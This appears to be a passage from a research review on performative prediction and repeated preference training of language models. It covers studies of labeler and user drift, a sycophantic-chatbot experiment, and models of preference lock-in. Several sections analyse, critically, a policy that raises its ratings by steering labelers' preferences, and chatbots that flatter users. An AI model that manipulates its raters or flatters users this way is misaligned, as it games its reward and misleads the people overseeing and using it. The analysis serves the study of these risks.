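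People generally preferred taking personal advice from close friends and family to taking it from the chatbot. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). But the weekly question was about the particular chatbot each person was using, so someone who had always liked agreement would give the agreeable chatbot a higher score from the start. The difference did appear early and then persist. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions for three turns each, without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, so a taste for agreement does not take three weeks to develop.

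The result on social satisfaction is harder to explain with fixed standards. People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises people's expectations of human relationships. In support of this, the difference was statistically linked to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. This would be a change in the standard people apply to each other rather than to AI. However, the researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, and several related measures showed no significant effect: time spent with others (d = −0.03), feeling understood by other people (d = −0.08) and intellectual humility (d = 0.01).

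Participants also rated the chatbot after every session. Only the rating for feeling understood rose over the three weeks, while the others stayed flat or fell slightly. Perceived usefulness did not grow as it had in the DeepMind study, even though these participants had more than twice as many sessions.

### Bringing back the first model

Kirk and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings and gave it back to them, but only once. Three experiments with simpler tasks repeated this cycle for 6 to 14 rounds. In the last round or soon after, some users got the first model again, which makes it possible to distinguish improvement in the model from change in the people.

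In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), a model wrote instructions for players of a card-collecting game. It learned from what the players did and from their yes-or-no answers on whether each instruction was correct and well written. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022), people instead gave the instructions and marked a software agent's moves as good or bad while it carried them out. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), people described abstract pictures for a model to pick out, and the model learned from the wording of their replies, such as a "yes" or a correction.

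| The model's task | Rounds | First model's success at the start | First model's success when it returned | Last model's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 14 | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% |
| Following instructions | 11 | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| Picking out pictures | 6 | 31% | 33% | 82% |

People who gave the agent instructions got better at working with it, which accounted for about a fifth of the total gain. In the picture task, people began using shorter descriptions and fewer different words, but this made almost no difference to how well the first model did.

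These figures measure task success, which can change as people get better or worse at working with a model, even if their idea of a good response stays the same. All three teams reported how the first model performed when it was brought back, but not how people judged it, though they probably had those judgments in their logs. In the instruction-writing experiment, the share of "yes" answers on correctness rose from 47.9% to 78.6% as the model improved. If people had said "yes" to the returning first model less than 47.9% of the time, while completing its tasks just as often, that would have been good evidence that their standards had risen.

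### Labelers who were watched for drift

An early OpenAI project comes closest to following labelers while models are repeatedly trained on their labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts in batches. The team trained a series of reward models, each on all the labels collected so far, and gave labelers summaries from the resulting policies to compare. The team worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the labelers' criteria, so in most batches it included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from a model trained only on human examples, and recorded how often labelers preferred each.

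The team reports that this rate stayed "relatively constant, within noise", but gives no figures. It was also hiring new labelers, whose choices could have masked a change among the experienced ones. Over the project, the labelers compared human summaries with several generations of the baseline model, so the check may not always have used the same one.

A check like this can miss a drift that matters. If each batch contained 400 of these comparisons, chance could move the result by about five points either way, so a real shift from 50% to 55% might pass as noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that shift adds 0.2 to the difference in reward, and at β = 0.1 it changes the best policy's odds by a factor of seven. The check also detects only changes in how labelers weigh qualities that differ between the two kinds of summary. It would not have detected labelers growing tired of a habit found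 only in the later policies, or a general rise in their standards.

### How much drift the evidence leaves room for

The largest shift over several weeks was the 12-point rise in choosing an AI among people who had personal conversations with ChatGPT. If labelers' choices between two responses shifted as much, an even split would become 62% to 38%. OpenAI's team would probably have noticed a change that large in how labelers compared its summaries, but it could have missed a drift of a few points. Nobody has published a comparable check for warmth, flattery or length.

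Evidence on whether people's standards rise as they use AI is mixed. Ratings of how appropriate an unchanged chatbot was stayed flat over five days, and most session ratings were flat or slightly lower over three weeks, but the share of Chatbot Arena voters rejecting both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Standards may rise too slowly to show up within a few weeks, which would explain these results, but the people, tasks and questions differed so much that this is only a guess.

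No published study appears to have tracked the same labelers' standards while a language model was retrained on their labels over several rounds. Most researchers who followed users kept the model fixed to study the effects of exposure to it. Those who retrained on users' feedback were testing whether the model improved, so they reported success rates. Kirk and colleagues studied both people and a model trained on those people's preferences, but they trained it only once and asked about general principles. The theory of performative prediction uses the term "sensitivity" for how far judgments move when the model changes, and this therefore remains unmeasured for preference labeling. A company that buys weekly batches of comparisons could measure it by having long-serving labelers and new recruits rate the first model's responses in every round.

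## What performative prediction says about repeated retraining

Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the data they are later given. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, which congests it. In preference training, the model may change labelers' standards. The theory gives a condition under which repeated retraining still converges. It also shows that training a policy to account for its effect on labelers can raise its ratings while making it worse by the labelers' original standards.

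*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative forecast of the economy would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. A graph of outcomes against forecasts must then meet the line where the two are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

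### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, applied this idea to trained models. Let θ be a model's parameters, z a piece of data, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on it. The distribution map D gives, for each model, the data that will follow its deployment. A model's performative risk is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

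A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The two can differ because another model might do better on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Someone who ignored the forecast's effect would predict 70%. The stable forecast is 76.7%, because the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 90%, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. A more lopsided coin is easier to predict, so a forecaster can reduce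 the error by exaggerating, which makes the coin more lopsided. The average squared error is 0.179 at the stable forecast and 0.170 at 90%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a model can predict well. It can fit current conditions better, which they call learning, or push the data towards conditions it predicts well, which they call steering.

### When retraining converges

Ordinary retraining ignores steering. Each round finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that followed the last deployment, a procedure called repeated risk minimisation:

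θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ).

Whether it converges depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.
- Strong convexity, c, is a minimum curvature. As the parameters change, the loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as the parabola cθ²/2.
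- Smoothness, s, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when either the data or the parameters change.

Suppose the loss is c-strongly convex and s-smooth, and the data distribution shifts by at most ε (in Wasserstein distance) per unit change in the model's parameters. If ε < c/s, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εs/c.

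To see why, take two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most sεd at any point. Each loss has a curvature of at least c, so their minimums are at most sεd/c apart. One round of retraining thus leaves the two models at most εs/c times as far apart as before. If that factor is below one, the gap shrinks every round and all starting points lead to the same model.

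Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is dropped. Take the loss yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and deploying θ produces data y = εθ. For fixed y, this loss has no curvature in θ. If θ starts out positive, y is positive, so retraining gives θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next round gives θ = 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is.

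These counterexamples show that no weaker condition guarantees convergence for every problem, but retraining may still converge on a particular problem when ε is above the limit. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model while applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded characteristics to get better scores. The theorem guaranteed convergence only at the lowest sensitivity they tried, 0.01, but retraining also converged within a few rounds at other low values. It diverged when the sensitivity was very high.

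A second theorem bounds how much worse ordinary retraining does because it ignores its effect on the data. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, every stable model lies within 2Lε/c of every optimal one. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal when people react only slightly.

### Separating responses from labels

In preference training, a data point consists of a prompt x, two responses and a choice. If the policy π generates both responses, the probability that a labeler sees them and chooses y₁ is

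probability of the prompt × π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) × P_π(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x).

The middle part is the probability that the policy gives these responses, and a change in it is called response shift. The last part is the probability that the labeler prefers y₁. It has a subscript because labelers' standards may depend on the policy whose responses they have been reading. If the labeler's standards are fixed, the subscript can be dropped, and the policy affects only which responses the labeler sees.

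A loop is therefore performative even when the labeler is frozen, and Wolf and colleagues describe their own experiment this way. They treat the reward model as the deployed model and policy training as part of the distribution map, since a new reward model leads to a new policy and so to new responses. In their account, a stable reward model would no longer be overoptimised, because retraining it after optimising a policy against it would return the same model.

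That conclusion is too strong. In the earlier page-length example, the reward model was stable, yet labelers were getting longer responses than they wanted. Stability means only that retraining on the loop's own data no longer changes the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

If labelers' standards also respond to the policy, the training data becomes sensitive to the policy in a second way. Experiments with frozen labelers can measure only how the responses change, so a loop that converges in such an experiment could still fail to converge with human labelers.

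### A trait that labelers come to like

A small example shows what drifting standards add. Suppose responses have some trait, such as warmth, at level t. Labelers' liking for it is

m = 1 + 0.25t,

so it grows as the policy displays more of the trait. The measured reward is mt − t²/2, where the second part reflects that too much warmth becomes tiresome. For labelers with a fixed m, the best level is t = m. In the terms of the theorem, the sensitivity is 0.25, and the strong convexity and smoothness are both 1, so retraining should converge.

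A policy starts with none of the trait. Labelers have m = 1, so the first round of training raises the level to 1. Their liking then rises to 1.25, so the second round raises the level to 1.25. Each increase is a quarter the size of the one before, so the next rounds give 1.31 and 1.33, where the process settles.

Now suppose training counts the policy's effect on labelers. It then maximises

(1 + 0.25t)t − t²/2 = t − 0.25t²,

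which peaks at t = 2. The table compares the three levels, with win rates against a response that lacks the trait, under the Bradley-Terry model. The "original standard" is that of labelers with m = 1.

| Training | Level | Reward from exposed labelers | Win rate with exposed labelers | Reward by the original standard | Win rate by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the original standard | 1 | 0.75 | 68% | 0.50 | 62% |
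| Repeated retraining | 1.33 | 0.89 | 71% | 0.44 | 61% |
| Counts the effect on labelers | 2 | 1.00 | 73% | 0 | 50% |

A developer who saw only the exposed labelers' choices would rank the three policies in exactly the wrong order. By the original standard, the performative optimum is no better than a response without the trait.

At level 2, the exposed labelers' liking for the trait is 1.5, so they too would prefer a different level, 1.5. Training stays at 2 because reducing the level would also reduce their liking. If the labelers stayed as they are at the stable point, moving from 1.33 to 2 would lower the reward by 0.22. But the move also increases their liking, which adds 0.33, for a net gain of 0.11.

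The distance theorem holds here, but its bound is loose. If the trait cannot exceed 2, the theorem implies that the stable and optimal levels differ by at most 1, and the actual difference is 0.67.

The drift in this example would be hard to notice because exposure to level 1 raises its win rate from 62% to 68%, a change barely larger than the noise in a check with 400 comparisons.

### Stronger reactions

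Replace 0.25 with a general strength ε. Retraining now settles at 1/(1 − ε), provided ε is between 0 and 1. Counting the effect on labelers gives a reward of t + (ε − 0.5)t², which peaks at 1/(1 − 2ε) if ε is below 0.5. (Perdomo and colleagues' coin follows the same two formulas, up to a constant.)

| Strength of the reaction, ε | Level where retraining settles | Its value by the original standard | Best level counting the effect on labelers | Its value by the original standard |
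|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.28 | 5 | −7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | No limit | |
| 0.75 | 4 | −4 | No limit | |
| 1 or more | Does not settle | | No limit | |

The performative optimum disappears at 0.5. From that point, every increase in the trait raises labelers' liking for it enough to make the increase a net gain, so training that counts this effect would increase the trait as far as possible. Ordinary retraining still converges, but above 0.5 it settles at a level the original labelers would consider worse than none of the trait, so convergence doesn't show that the result is good. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that performative risk can be concave, with no interior minimum, even when the conditions for retraining to converge hold.

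At a strength of 1, repeated retraining raises the level without limit, through 1, 2, 3 and so on. At 1.25 the steps grow each time, and the levels are 1, 2.25, 3.81 and 5.77. In practice something would stop the rise. If responses could not exceed level 5, the policy at a strength of 1.25 would reach 5 in the fourth round and stay there. That policy would count as stable, because retraining would produce the same policy again.

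Labelers might instead grow tired of the trait. Suppose their liking falls by 1.25 for each unit of the trait, and the level cannot go below zero. Retraining from a level of 0 gives a level of 1, which makes labelers dislike the trait, so the next round removes it. Labelers then like it again, so the level alternates between 1 and 0. Training each round on the last two rounds of data dampens the swings. The levels are then 1, 0.38, 0.14, 0.68 and 0.49, eventually settling at 0.44.

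Pooling old and new data cannot correct a drift towards the policy in the same way. Once the policy stops changing, every round gives the same data, so pooling does not change the stable level. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves a related result for a wider class of problems. Averaging the data from two deployments raises by about 15% the limit on a ratio that combines sensitivity with the shape of the loss. If the average includes more than five deployments, the guarantee is weaker than with the latest data alone.

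### Foresight about a reward model and about people

Gauthier and colleagues also train a policy to account for its own effects, but in their setting this helps people. In the page-length example, adding the steering term brought responses close to the length labelers wanted. Both kinds of foresight use the same calculus to follow the policy's effect through whatever reacts to it, though they differ in what reacts.

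A reward model estimates what people want. If people's utility is fixed, the estimate can become more or less accurate, but its target does not change. Taking the next reward model into account when training a policy discourages the policy from exploiting errors that new labels will correct.

When labelers' preferences change in response to the model, the training target changes too. In the trait example, the reward model is exactly right about what labelers like at every stage. The extra reward at level 2 comes from changing what they like, and a better reward model would only measure that gain more accurately.

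A developer trying for one kind of foresight could easily get the other. The lookahead version of Gauthier and colleagues' method treats a response whose score has just risen as underrated and gives it a bonus, which is reasonable with fixed labelers. But if labelers have come to like warmth because the policy is warm, the scores of warm responses will rise, and the method will reward the policy for becoming even warmer. This is a prediction, since Gauthier and colleagues tested the method only with fixed labelers.

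Other research on performative prediction gives similar warnings about the effects on people. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) points out that an optimal model makes the data "favourable" only to its own goal. If the data describe people, the model gets them to behave in ways that make them easy to classify, which may not be good for them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a case in which people pay to change how they look to a classifier. Under standard assumptions about their behaviour, the performatively optimal rule maximises a measure of the burden it puts on them.

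The amount of influence matters too. In a simple example from *Performative Power* (2022), a firm that anticipates how people will react sets a higher bar for approving them than a firm that treats their behavior as fixed, and the gap grows with the firm's power over them. Competition reduces that power, and in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's model, two firms offering identical services are enough to eliminate it. By analogy, a company should have less influence over labelers who also use its competitors' models, although labelers may still get used to a habit that all the models share.

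Steering is not always harmful. If the trait is careful sourcing, and labelers value it more after seeing it done well, most people would trust the later standard over the original one. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* also allows for changes that benefit both the people and the firm. Performative risk cannot distinguish harmful steering from beneficial steering, because it measures each model by whatever standard people hold after its deployment.

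### Finding the optimum

A performative optimum is hard to find, which offers some protection against reaching a harmful one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a developer can check a model's stability using only the data from that model's deployment. To check that the model is optimal, the developer must compare it with every other model, judging each on the data that would follow its deployment. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that every method then available for finding the optimum relied on strong assumptions about how people respond.

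A company could still move towards the optimum without modelling labelers. Some methods that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review work by deploying slightly different models, measuring each one's result after people have reacted, and moving in the direction that did better. A company that tries several versions of a policy for a few weeks each and keeps the one with the best ratings at the end of its trial is doing a crude version of this search. In the trait example, it would move gradually from 1.33 towards 2.

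### Does regularisation stabilise the loop?

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the theory to policies that act over several steps. Deploying a policy changes both the rewards for its actions and the states those actions lead to. A recommender system, for example, can change both who visits a site and what they do there. As in the original theory, an optimal policy gets the highest reward in the environment it creates, while a stable policy is the best response to its own environment.

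A stable policy may not have the highest average reward, even with a single state and two actions. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy takes action A with probability p, and the reward is ½ − εp for A and ½ + εp for B. Never taking A is stable, because both actions then have a reward of ½. But taking A a quarter of the time raises B's reward, and the average reward rises to ½ + ε/8.

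To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Each round of retraining maximises

sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) − (λ/2) · sum of d(s, a)²,

using the rewards and transitions that followed the last deployment. The penalty encourages the policy to spread its visits across states and actions. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

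λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, εᵣ and εₚ are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. The changing transitions complicate the proof, because they alter which values of d are possible. Mandal and colleagues get around this by working with the dual of the optimisation problem, a reformulation that doesn't have this difficulty.

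The theorem guarantees that retraining converges with enough regularisation, but the amount required can be very large. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, εᵣ = 0.01 and transitions that never change, λ has to exceed about 76,000. If no single reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so such a penalty would leave the rewards with almost no influence on the policy. A much smaller λ was enough in some tests that Mandal and colleagues ran in a small grid world, where one agent chose the direction of travel and others could overrule it. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents' behaviour changed smoothly, and failed when they reacted very abruptly. When the tests kept the response fixed and varied λ, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and converged faster as λ increased.

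A similar penalty works in the trait example. With a reaction strength of 1.25, the level grows without limit under ordinary retraining. If a penalty of t²/2 is added to the measured reward, the first three levels are 0.5, 0.81 and 1.01, and the level eventually settles at 1.33. But if labelers didn't react at all, the same penalty would hold the level at 0.5, half of what they want.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) shows that regularisation can also make the performative optimum easier to reach. Chen and Huang reward the policy for randomness, measured by its entropy. If this reward is strong enough relative to the environment's reaction, any policy that small changes cannot improve is performatively optimal. Their algorithm finds such a policy by testing small variations. A reward for randomness can therefore help training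 find the performative optimum, which in the trait example is the policy that scores worst by the original standard.

Language-model training uses the KL penalty instead of these regularisers. The entropy reward is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that gives every action the same probability, which suggests that the usual penalty is stabilising too. But none of these theorems proves that for preference training, and the results from Mandal and colleagues and from Chen and Huang apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions.

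Wolf and colleagues doubt that the convergence theorem covers iterated preference training, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the policy trained against it. The formula for the best penalised policy supports this reasoning and shows that the size of the change depends on the penalty weight, β. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and the reference model gives them equally often. If the reward of one then rises by 0.1 relative to the other, its share under the best policy rises from 50% to 52.5% at β = 1, to 73% at β = 0.1, and to almost 100% at β = 0.0001, the value in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

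The same formula shows how a weak penalty could magnify a small drift in standards. Suppose labelers are indifferent between two styles when the policy uses each half the time. As one style goes from never used to always used, let its reward rise by 0.6 relative to the other, which takes labelers from choosing it 43% of the time to 57%. If every round uses the same even-handed reference model, the outcome depends on β:

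- At β = 1, retraining settles at an even mix, wherever it starts.
- At β = 0.1, a slight initial lead for either style grows until the policy uses that style 93% of the time. Labelers then choose it in only 56% of comparisons.

In this example, retraining always leads to the even mix if the shift in reward is less than 4β. Above that, there are two stable policies, and the starting point determines which one results. Each would look optimal on the data it produces. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) finds something similar in a network of people who react to predictions. If the predictions affect people strongly enough, several outcomes can each make the predictions accurate, and some leave people better off than others.

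### Neural networks

The original convergence theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in the parameters. A network can usually produce the same predictions with many different parameter values, so there may be no single minimum for retraining to approach.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by looking at predictions instead of parameters. They assume that people react only to what a model predicts, so two networks with the same predictions produce the same data. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the prediction, which is true of squared error for any network. If people's reactions are weak enough, retraining converges to a single set of predictions, or to a small region around one when the network can represent some pairs of functions but not their averages.

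They also tested the idea on real data with simulated reactions. People the classifier was likely to reject could change some features and try again, as someone might edit a social media post after a moderation system blocks it. Retraining neural networks produced stable classifiers, although the researchers had designed the reactions to satisfy their theorem's assumptions.

The result requires a stricter limit on how the data may change. Mofakhami and colleagues measure the change by the chi-squared divergence, which grows very large when a response becomes much more common. This divergence is one less than the average squared probability ratio in the earlier limit on reward model error. In the three-response example there, the divergence was about 0.7 after light training and 36 after heavy training. For a policy 200 nats from its starting point, it would be at least e²⁰⁰ − 1. A finite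 limit may exist in such cases, but it would be too large to guarantee anything useful.

The Bradley-Terry loss causes another difficulty because it depends only on differences between scores, so it has no curvature when all scores rise together. Its curvature also shrinks as the differences grow, from 0.24 at a difference of 0.5 to 0.007 at a difference of 5. A developer can add curvature by penalising large scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest a quadratic penalty of this kind for losses that are convex but not strongly convex. But the penalty does not ensure that the policy responds smoothly to the reward model, which is also required.

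### Labelers who remember earlier models

The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Under this assumption, a labeler who has spent a year reading warm responses would return to their old standard as soon as the developer brought back the first policy. If the effects of exposure last, two labelers could judge the same policy differently because they had read different policies before it.

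In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) allow for this by making each round's environment depend on both the current policy and the previous environment. One of their examples is chatbot users, who adapt gradually after the chatbot changes. They assume that under a fixed policy, the environment eventually settles into a form that does not depend on its history. With enough regularisation, retraining after every round still converges to a stable policy.

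Rank and colleagues also study a version that keeps each policy in place for several rounds before retraining, which gives the environment time to adjust. When the environment reacts weakly to the policy, this version needs less regularisation and fewer retrainings. A third version also combines data from several rounds, so it needs fewer samples per round, and it converged fastest in their simulations.

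For preference training, this suggests leaving a policy in place until labelers' judgments of it stop changing, then training the next one. A weekly schedule might be too fast if labelers' standards take months to adjust. Waiting would show more accurately what labelers want after exposure to the policy, but the developer would still need unexposed labelers to find out what people wanted before it.

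## When the model and people's preferences change together

In the trait example, labelers' preferences depended only on the current policy. A fuller model lets preferences carry over from one round to the next, so they can depend on everything people have seen. In models of this kind, an early lead can grow until it crowds out every alternative, but reference data (data from outside the loop) can prevent this. These models don't settle which preferences a developer should train on once the language model has changed them.

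### Preferences that follow the output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a platform that trains a generative model on the outputs its users pick. The model produces a limited number of kinds of item, such as images of airplanes or cats, and pₜ(x) is the probability that it produces item x in round t. Each item has a vector of features φ(x), of length one. Users have a preference vector wₜ, which gives each feature a weight, and an item's reward is the weighted sum wₜ · φ(x). A round has three steps:

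1. The model produces K candidates. Users pick a candidate with probability proportional to exp(τ · reward), where τ is the sharpness of their choices. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model with every reward multiplied by τ.
2. The platform trains the next model on a mixture of picked items and reference data. The picked items make up a share η of the mixture, called the synthetic share.
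3. Users' preferences move a fraction α of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

If K is very large and the new model learns its training data perfectly, the second and third steps are

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · pₜ(x) · exp(τ wₜ · φ(x)) / Zₜ,

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − α) · wₜ + α · (average of φ(x) over the new model's output),

where p_ref is the make-up of the reference data and Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to one.

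Without reference data, the first formula becomes the earlier formula for training that continues from last round's policy, with 1/τ in place of β. The model would therefore eventually produce only the item with the highest reward, even if users' preferences never changed.

Drift matters because it can change which item wins. Suppose there are two items with no features in common. Users' weights are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, and τ is 5, so they pick A over B 62% of the time. But the model starts out producing A only 10% of the time. With no reference data, A's share of the output then develops as follows:

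| Drift rate α | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 33% | 58% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 31% | 50% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

When preferences change slowly, item A, which people liked at the start, takes over. When they change quickly, people get used to item B before A has time to spread, and A disappears.

### Lock-in and the single equilibrium

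Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and users' preferences match its features exactly. Each of these equilibria is therefore performatively stable. They also prove that a model close enough to one of these equilibria will converge to it, with the share of all other items shrinking by at least a fixed factor each round. They call this "winner lock-in".

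For items with no features in common, the lock-in theorem applies only if one item already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and users' preferences are within a distance of 0.25 of that item's features. It therefore describes the end of the process and doesn't show which item will win from an even start.

With enough reference data, the system has one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Wei and colleagues prove this under the condition

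η · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τ · e^(4τ).

L_p limits how much one round of selection can widen the gap between two models. L_w limits how much the picked items can differ when two groups of users with different preferences choose from the same model. The condition ensures that the reference data shrink both gaps faster than selection and drift can widen them. If preferences were fixed, η · L_p < 1 would be enough, so the term 2L_w is needed only because preferences drift.

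This guarantee has almost no practical use. At τ = 5, L_p is about 970 million and L_w about 4.9 billion, so the synthetic share must be below about one part in ten billion. A training set of 5,000 images could not include any synthetic images. Even at τ = 1, the limit on the synthetic share is 0.28%.

The true limit can be far higher, because the two constants allow for the worst case. The formulas can be solved directly for the two items above if the reference data is split evenly between them and K is very large. The even mix is then the only equilibrium as long as the synthetic share is below 1/(1 + τ/2), which is 29% at τ = 5. Above that share, two more equilibria appear, one favoring each item. With τ still at 5 and half the data synthetic, the item that gets ahead settles at 73% of the output.

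### Airplanes and cats

Wei and colleagues tested the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users picked 5,000, and the researchers trained the model on the result for 1,000 steps. They set τ to 5 and α to 0.01. Without reference data, when users at first preferred only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users at first preferred only cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% reference data, all classes kept close to equal shares whichever class users preferred at first.

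These users had a strong initial preference, favouring an airplane over any other picture by about 148 to 1. In the idealised formula, this would raise the share of airplanes from 10% to 94% in a single round. The share probably rose more slowly in the experiment because only about 1,000 of the first 10,000 candidates were airplanes, so they could fill no more than about a fifth of the 5,000 places unless some images were picked twice.

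Drift also had little effect, because at a rate of 0.01 at least 82% of the original preference remains after 20 rounds. The experiment therefore mostly shows what selection does when preferences hardly change. Raising the rate to 0.3 delayed the concentration on airplanes but didn't prevent it. Users' preferences first moved towards the mixed output, making users less selective, then moved back as airplanes became more common. Changing the rate affected only the speed of concentration here because all classes started level, but it changed which item won in the two-item example, where one item started far ahead.

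The runs with 90% reference data are weaker evidence for the single equilibrium than they look. After 20 rounds, one group of users still mostly wanted airplanes and the other cats, so the two systems had not reached the same state. The class shares had to be similar whatever users wanted. If a tenth of the reference data are airplanes and 10% of the training data are synthetic, a model that learns its data perfectly can produce at most 9% + 10% = 19% airplanes. With half the data synthetic, the cap is 55%, and airplanes levelled off at around 50% in the experiment.

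The pattern also appeared with text. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote short news items for users who initially wanted only sports, and by round ten more than 90% of its output was about sports. The results were noisier, and GPT-2 produced the four topics in unequal shares even when it trained only on reference data that contained them equally.

### Choosing the reference data

Reference data also guarantee each class they contain a minimum share of the training set. If reference data make up a third of the training set and a quarter of them are frogs, about 8% of the training data are frogs even if users never pick one. Wei and colleagues use this minimum to find the cheapest reference data that keep chosen classes above a given share. In their test, four classes had to stay above 8%, and the researchers assigned them costs 25 to 30 times that of an airplane. A mixture designed for this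 target met it with 33% reference data, at a cost of 44,043 units. With an equal mixture of all ten classes, all four missed the target at 50% reference data, which cost 41,000 units, and met it at 80%, which cost 65,600.

In preference training, the closest equivalent would be to mix responses written by people, or by models outside the loop, into each round. Labelers would then keep seeing styles they had stopped choosing, and could still discover that they liked them. But people's preferences settle near whatever the mixture contains, so the developer would partly decide what people end up preferring. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could filter out particular content.

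The weakest part of the model is the drift, which Wei and colleagues assume. They cite experiments in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions and AI help made people's writing more alike, but none of these provides a value for α. PRISM-X found almost no change in people's stated preferences over 22 months, and Chatbot Arena voters became harder to satisfy, which a model of growing attachment would not predict. Wei and colleagues' appendix considers preferences that respond less to large gaps, but these still move towards the output. If people tire of what they see most, the lock-in result would not apply.

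### Beliefs that return as evidence

Beliefs can also circulate between people and models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people who learn from a model trained on human opinions may mistake their own opinions, repeated by the model, for new evidence, and eventually become certain of something false.

In one mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a noisy measurement every round. The AI combines everyone's estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each person combines their own measurements with the AI's estimate, which they give a weight of λ₂. People add the AI's confidence to their own as if it were an independent source, even though it learned from them. They therefore count their earlier beliefs again each time the AI's estimate reflects those beliefs back to them.

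Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies this recycled confidence by (N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂. If the product is below one, the recycled confidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above one, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while the measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so the errors in the first few measurements become permanent. With 100 people and weights of 0.11 in both directions, the product is 1.21, and 50 round trips multiply the early confidence by almost 14,000.

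Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because large groups meet it even with little trust. They also say that people may trust each source less as a group grows. The result also depends on this AI adding up people's confidence. If it instead averaged their beliefs, with a weight of 1/(N − 1) for each person, the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own measurements.

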